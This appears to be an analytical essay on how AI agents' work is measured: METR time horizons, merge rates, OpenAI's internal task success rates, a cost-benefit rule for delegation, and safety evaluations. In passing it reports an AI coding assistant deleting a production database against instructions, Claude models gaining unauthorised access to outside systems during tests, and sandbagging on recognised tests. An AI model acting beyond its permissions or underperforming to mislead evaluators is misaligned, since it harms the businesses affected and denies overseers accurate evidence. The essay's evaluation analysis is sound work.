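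METR tried a better check, which was to compare doubling times directly. Scoring by the tests gave a doubling time 9.8 months shorter than scoring by the maintainers' decisions, but the confidence interval runs from 158 months shorter to 2 months longer. METR says an interval that wide is hard to take seriously.

### The argument over stalled merge rates

The LessWrong post *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew the bolder conclusion from METR's chart that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. It looked only at how often maintainers accepted changes, and argued that this rate may have jumped around the end of 2024 but had not improved since early 2025.

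The post tested three descriptions of the data: a gentle upward slope, a single step and a flat line. For each, it left out one model, fitted the description to the other four and predicted the missing merge rate. The flat line predicted best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the slope.

After taking square roots, the typical error is about 11.4 percentage points for the sloped line and 10 for the flat line, a small difference when there are only five models. A merge rate from 95 tasks already has a standard error of four or five points. The test also puts the sloped line at a disadvantage. To predict the oldest model, a line fitted to the other four has to extrapolate back eight months from data that span only seven, so it can miss badly even when there is a real trend.

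The flat line performed best over the whole period, even though METR saw a large increase in accepted work from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its result therefore can't rule out a smaller increase later. Merge rates also leave out progress below the threshold for merging, such as Claude Opus 4's shift from failing patches to working but untidy ones.

Replies to the post raised other objections. One pointed out that the sample mixed different classes of model, that a series of flagship models might have shown a clearer trend, and that the data stop before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many programmers considered a noticeable jump. Another called "mergeable" vague, since the owner of a one-person project may happily merge code that a large project would refuse, and guessed that people's first submissions to open-source projects succeed less than half the time. METR's golden baseline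 partly addresses this second objection.

A more sympathetic reply suggested that models improve in occasional jumps while the harnesses around them improve steadily. If so, METR would miss much of the progress that programmers noticed, because it used one harness for every model. The post conceded that there might have been another jump since Claude Sonnet 4.5, but said nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for newer models.

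### How fast acceptable work is catching up

Later evidence makes a complete stall unlikely but doesn't settle whether the gap is closing. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index, which relies on human judgement, rose more than sixfold in under a year, partly because of better tools and larger budgets. FrontierCode's published scores can't show whether the gap has closed for newer coding models.

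METR's November update includes tasks that need judgement, such as designing a new evaluation of AI models for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Yet METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, so the bar must be lower than what they would want from a colleague. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

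Other comparisons suggest that some qualities lag. Later models' patches were no better written on the tasks that earlier models could also solve, and agents' reliability has risen more slowly than their accuracy.

The speed at which passing work improves is much better established. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how METR treats human completion times. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people, and the effect of that is untested. All these checks rely on the automated marks, so they can't show whether acceptable work has the same doubling time.

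### OpenAI's estimates for its own research

The quality gap matters most for forecasts of automated AI research, because AI that speeds up its own development would bring every later milestone closer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish the work its researchers give them.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
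|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) explains that OpenAI estimated which tasks succeeded and how long a person would have needed to do them. A task counts as a success if the agent completed it without human intervention. The tasks are real requests from people who wanted the results, which is a clear advantage over a benchmark. But an agent can finish without help and still produce work that its user has to redo, so the measure is closer to passing a test than to getting a maintainer's approval.

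OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do. This could change the average success rate a lot, because success from August to mid-October ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers split their requests equally between these two kinds of work, the average would be 52%. If monitoring then grew to three-quarters of requests, the average would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the agents.

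Applying a quality standard would lower the completion rates and might change the trend, because the same reported rates are consistent with different growth in usable work. If researchers could use 60% of the completed work as it stood in both months, usable completions of the shorter tasks would have risen from 14% to 28%, still a doubling. If the usable share had dropped from 80% to 60% as agents took on more, usable completions would have risen from 18% to 28%. If the share had improved from 60% to 80%, they would have risen from 14% to 37%.

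Researchers' comments suggest that the usable share is well below 100%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed by OpenAI criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. The success rate can also understate the agents' usefulness, because a task that needed one short correction counts as a failure even if the agent saved its user three hours.

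### Why real work gives shorter horizons

Fitting the logistic curve to OpenAI's two bands gives a rough 50% time horizon for this work of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tasks. The October figure is also far shorter than the working week that METR's tests give for GPT-6 Astra.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's horizons with OpenAI's and Google's internal horizons at 80% success. The METR horizons, which Naam estimates from a general index of capability, are 33 times longer than OpenAI's for matched models and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam argues that the gap is growing and that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overestimate what AI can do in practice.

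Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of 80%. On the same rough curves, OpenAI's 80% point moved only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, while the 50% point more than doubled. Agents had improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve and put the 80% point much further below the 50% point. Two bands are far too little data for exact figures, especially for tasks of about 15 minutes. But the same results can suggest rapid progress at the 50% point and almost none at the 80% point.

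The 33-fold difference is too large to attribute to quality alone. OpenAI's requests come from real projects, with unclear goals and context that an agent may not have, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained. Some requests may be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. The METR figure in the comparison is also extrapolated from other benchmarks rather than measured. Naam's evidence is a good reason not to treat METR's horizons as the length of real tasks agents can take over. It is weaker evidence about the growth rate, since OpenAI's figures cover a few months in which the mix of tasks was changing.

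### From completed tasks to faster research

Research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of tasks agents complete. According to the January note for METR, an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. Suppose a researcher used to step in ten times a day for six minutes each time, and now steps in five times for twelve. The agent completes more by itself, but the researcher still spends an hour a day on repairs. Estimating the real gain requires recording how long people spend prompting agents, waiting for them and checking their output.

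AI companies measure their progress in different ways, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, which is a looser standard than OpenAI's. Some of the ratings also come from Claude itself.

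In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The estimate also covers only tasks with clear goals, so if the models' judgement is improving more slowly, research that depends on judgement will have sped up by less.

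## What the quality gap means for deployment decisions

A manager who is deciding whether to give a task to an agent doesn't need the agent's work to be perfect. Work that fails review can still be worth having if repairing it is quicker than starting from nothing. Work that nearly always passes can be a bad bargain if the rare failure is expensive. A simple rule covers both cases:

net value of delegating = human time saved − review time − time to fix − expected harm

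Expected harm is the chance that an error gets past review multiplied by the loss it would cause, measured in the same unit as the other terms. The calculation counts only the time and losses beyond what a colleague's work would have involved. If a colleague's work would have needed 15 minutes of review, a 20-minute review of the agent's work counts as five minutes. The agent's fee is also subtracted, though it is usually small next to a professional's pay.

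### Working the rule with METR's estimates

METR's 2025 study of an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplies rough values for two of these terms. (All figures are minutes per task.)

| | All 15 reviewed changes | The 4 that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Time the original work took a maintainer | 78 | 78 |
| Time to fix the agent's version | 42 | 26 |
| Saving before review | 36 | 52 |

The same agent therefore had a success rate of 38%, a mergeable rate of 0%, and a possible saving of about half an hour per task. Someone judging it by the success rate alone would expect finished work, but they might never use it if they knew only the mergeable rate.

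For planning, 36 minutes is the better figure. The tests came from the human version of each change, so a team using the agent wouldn't have them when the agent's work arrived and couldn't tell which changes needed only 26 minutes. A team could write its own tests first, but would have to subtract the time that took from the time the agent saved.

METR measured neither review time nor harm, and either could reverse the result. Suppose review takes 20 minutes, and one change in 50 contains a bug that the reviewer misses and that later wastes ten hours. The expected harm is 12 minutes per change, so delegating still saves 4 minutes. If one change in 20 contains such a bug, the expected harm is 30 minutes and delegating loses 14 minutes.

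METR calls the repair times very rough. The reviewers had the human version beside them, whereas a real user would have to work out what was wrong without it. If repairs actually take twice as long as the reviewers estimated, the average becomes 84 minutes and delegation loses time even before review. The 78 minutes is an average over all the tasks, and the agent may have passed the easier ones. If the four it passed took a maintainer 45 minutes each, the saving on them falls from 52 minutes to 19.

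METR took the tasks from the same projects it used in its randomised trial, in which developers were 19% slower with AI. Those developers worked alongside the AI instead of handing it whole tasks, so the trial doesn't refute the calculation, but it is a good reason to distrust an estimated saving until somebody has timed the work.

The averages don't account for a reviewer's option to throw bad work away, which favours delegation. If two tasks would each take a person 78 minutes, and the agent's versions need 10 and 110 minutes of repair, repairing both saves an average of 18 minutes per task. Repairing the first and redoing the second from scratch saves an average of 34 minutes, minus the time spent on review. This only works if the reviewer can quickly recognise a draft that isn't worth repairing.

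### Choosing a measure for each use

The terms of the rule that matter most depend on who sees the work before it takes effect.

| How the company uses the agent | Where poor work costs most | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews everything | Staff time | Review time and time to fix |
| Nobody reviews the work, but mistakes can be put right | Complaints and corrections | Gated success rate and pass^k |
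| The agent can take actions that nobody can undo | A single disaster | Worst-case severity |

When nobody reviews the work, the review and repair terms drop out, and the result depends on how much harm bad runs do. In Cao and colleagues' audit, GPT-5 passed 79% of its runs on τ-bench's retail tasks, but only 58% once broken rules and false statements counted as failures. Suppose a shop saves ten minutes of staff time per request but loses 30 minutes on each bad run, including the time to handle the request again. It saves 3.7 minutes per request if 21% of runs are bad, as the first rate implies, but loses 2.6 minutes if 42% are bad, as the stricter rate implies. The true figure is probably in between, since some violations would do the shop no harm.

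Pass^k isn't needed to calculate the average cost, which depends only on the average rate of bad runs, but it helps the shop decide which kinds of request to hand over completely. Four clean runs are a weak test, because an agent with an 80% chance of success on a task will succeed on all four 41% of the time. As a rule of thumb, n runs without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 3/n. Thirty clean runs therefore rule out a rate above about 10%, and 300 rule out a rate above about 1%.

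Averages are least useful when an action is irreversible. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI coding assistant from Replit that deleted a production database, which holds the live data a business depends on, despite instructions forbidding it. Suppose an agent saves an hour on every task but destroys 5,000 hours' worth of data once in 2,000 tasks. The expected harm is 2.5 hours per task, for a net loss of 1.5 hours. Yet these disasters lower the success rate by only 0.05 percentage points, and a trial of 500 tasks would most likely contain none of them.

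Testing alone is a slow way to rule out such events. By the same rule of thumb, showing that an agent causes a disaster in fewer than one run in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without one, or about $18,000 at the 2024 price of a τ-bench conversation. Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. That rate is far too low for anyone to demonstrate by running an agent repeatedly.

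A company can estimate the worst case from the agent's permissions before running any tests. If the agent can delete the only copy of the data, that is the worst case, however well the agent usually behaves. The company can make the worst case less severe by having the agent work on a copy, keeping backups out of its reach, or withholding permission to delete. A written instruction not to delete the data doesn't make it less severe, because the agent might not follow it.

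### Hard gates or graded penalties

Anyone scoring an agent's conduct has to decide how a violation affects the score. A hard gate sets the run's score to zero, while a graded penalty subtracts more for more serious violations.

Cao and colleagues favour gates. They object that existing frameworks let a good score on one quality make up for violations elsewhere, and argue that companies must reject corrupt successes outright. With a gate, the evaluator also doesn't have to choose weights, which a vendor could dispute or exploit.

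The main argument for penalties is that some violations are far more serious than others, but a gate fails a run for any of them. Gates also magnify a judge's mistakes. If each of six checks wrongly reports a violation in 2% of runs, and these errors are independent, an agent that commits no violations still fails about 11% of its runs. With penalties, a false alarm about a trivial violation lowers the score only slightly.

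The decision rule already penalizes each error according to its expected harm. A gate amounts to a penalty so large that no benefit could outweigh it. That makes sense when nobody can put an upper limit on the damage, or when the decision isn't the company's to make. For example, a shop can't accept a charge on a customer's behalf, though it can choose to tolerate slow replies.

Gating each run and then averaging the results doesn't protect against disasters. Suppose one agent has a gated success rate of 95% but deletes customer records in 1% of its runs, while another has a rate of 90% and all its failures are harmless delays. The first agent ranks higher by gated success rate, even though it is more dangerous. Treating safety as a separate hard constraint, as Rabanser and colleagues do, avoids this problem. The gravest violations must therefore be gated in the decision to deploy, and a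 sensible policy would keep a short list of violations that rule an agent out and penalize all other failures.

### What it costs to measure quality

Human judgement takes far more of people's time than automated tests, but not every method needs that time again for each new model. GDPval needs roughly 2,000 hours of professionals' time per model, because each of its 1,980 comparisons takes over an hour. The Remote Labor Index needs about 140 hours per agent, with three evaluators each spending 11 minutes on each of 240 projects. The maintainers who built FrontierCode spent more than 6,000 hours on its 150 tasks, but a program can now apply their rubrics to each new model.

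A company needs much less than this, because it only has to learn about its own work. If people already review everything, it can ask them to note how long they spend on review and repair, which takes almost no effort. Suppose the saving averages 16 minutes per task, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes between tasks. Fifty tasks then give a standard error of about 6 minutes, enough to distinguish the saving from zero. It is harder to find out how long the work would have taken without the agent. People's estimates are unreliable, as the developers in METR's trial showed, so the company should give some randomly chosen tasks to people working without the agent.

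If nobody reviews the work, the company has to pay for an audit. An LLM judge can read every run cheaply, but people should check a random sample of the runs it clears as well as those it flags.

Serious violations may be too rare for random samples to catch. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' real systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned a broader set of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.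 It found no other cases as severe. A person reading a thousand transcripts at random would almost certainly have found none of the four cases.

### Safety decisions, where a low score can mislead

Employers' usual mistake is to overestimate an agent, but underestimating one can be worse in a safety evaluation. Developers test whether a model could, for example, break into a computer network, and they treat a low success rate as evidence that it is safe to release, even though a failed attempt may contain most of what an attacker needs.

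If an attack has five stages and a model has an independent 60% chance of completing each, it completes the whole attack in 8% of its attempts. If a skilled person can repair any one failed stage, the chance of success rises to 34%. An attacker can also try repeatedly, and with 20 unaided attempts, at least one succeeds 80% of the time, so pass@k is a better guide to this danger than the average success rate. Poor quality doesn't offer much protection either, since an attacker has little reason to care whether the code is readable or follows a project's conventions.

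Evaluators can allow for this by recording how far each attempt got, what stopped it and how much help it would have needed to continue. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June, the model occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. A person working with the model could often correct that kind of failure with one more sentence, so it is weak evidence about what the two could do together. It matters more if the concern is a model acting alone.

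A test can also be too easy to show where a model's abilities end. When METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR concluded that these tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model had chosen poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. A success rate on well-defined tasks would not have revealed these faults of judgement.

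### A low-risk judgement that depends on limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. A developer can support such a claim by showing that its models are unable to do the damage, have no inclination to, or would be stopped by safeguards. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

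If a model is considered safe to deploy mainly because its ability is limited, an error in measuring that ability undermines the whole conclusion. Unreliability does give some protection, because a model acting secretly can't ask a person to fix its mistakes, and one mistake may expose it. A model with a 90% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, unnoticed, has a 12% chance of completing them all. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%. An evaluation that checked only single steps would show an improvement of nine percentage points, even though the chance of completing all 20 had grown almost sevenfold.

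Anthropic's argument starts from the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists include the possibility that it underestimates both these capabilities and how often its models recognise tests. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and its low score would then not be evidence that it lacks the ability or has good intentions.

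The review was also light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they relied largely on the developer's own measurements. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR (2026) likewise based its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's research abilities primarily on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and added a few tests of its own. That is far more evidence than one success rate, but if the benchmarks shared a flaw, such as ignoring partial progress, having 212 scores would not correct it.

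The quality of evidence also matters for a separate danger that METR has reviewed, that AI could automate research and development. In February, Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim. By November, METR had much better access to Anthropic's private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. When a model is that close to a threshold, even a modest underestimate of its abilities can delay the warning.
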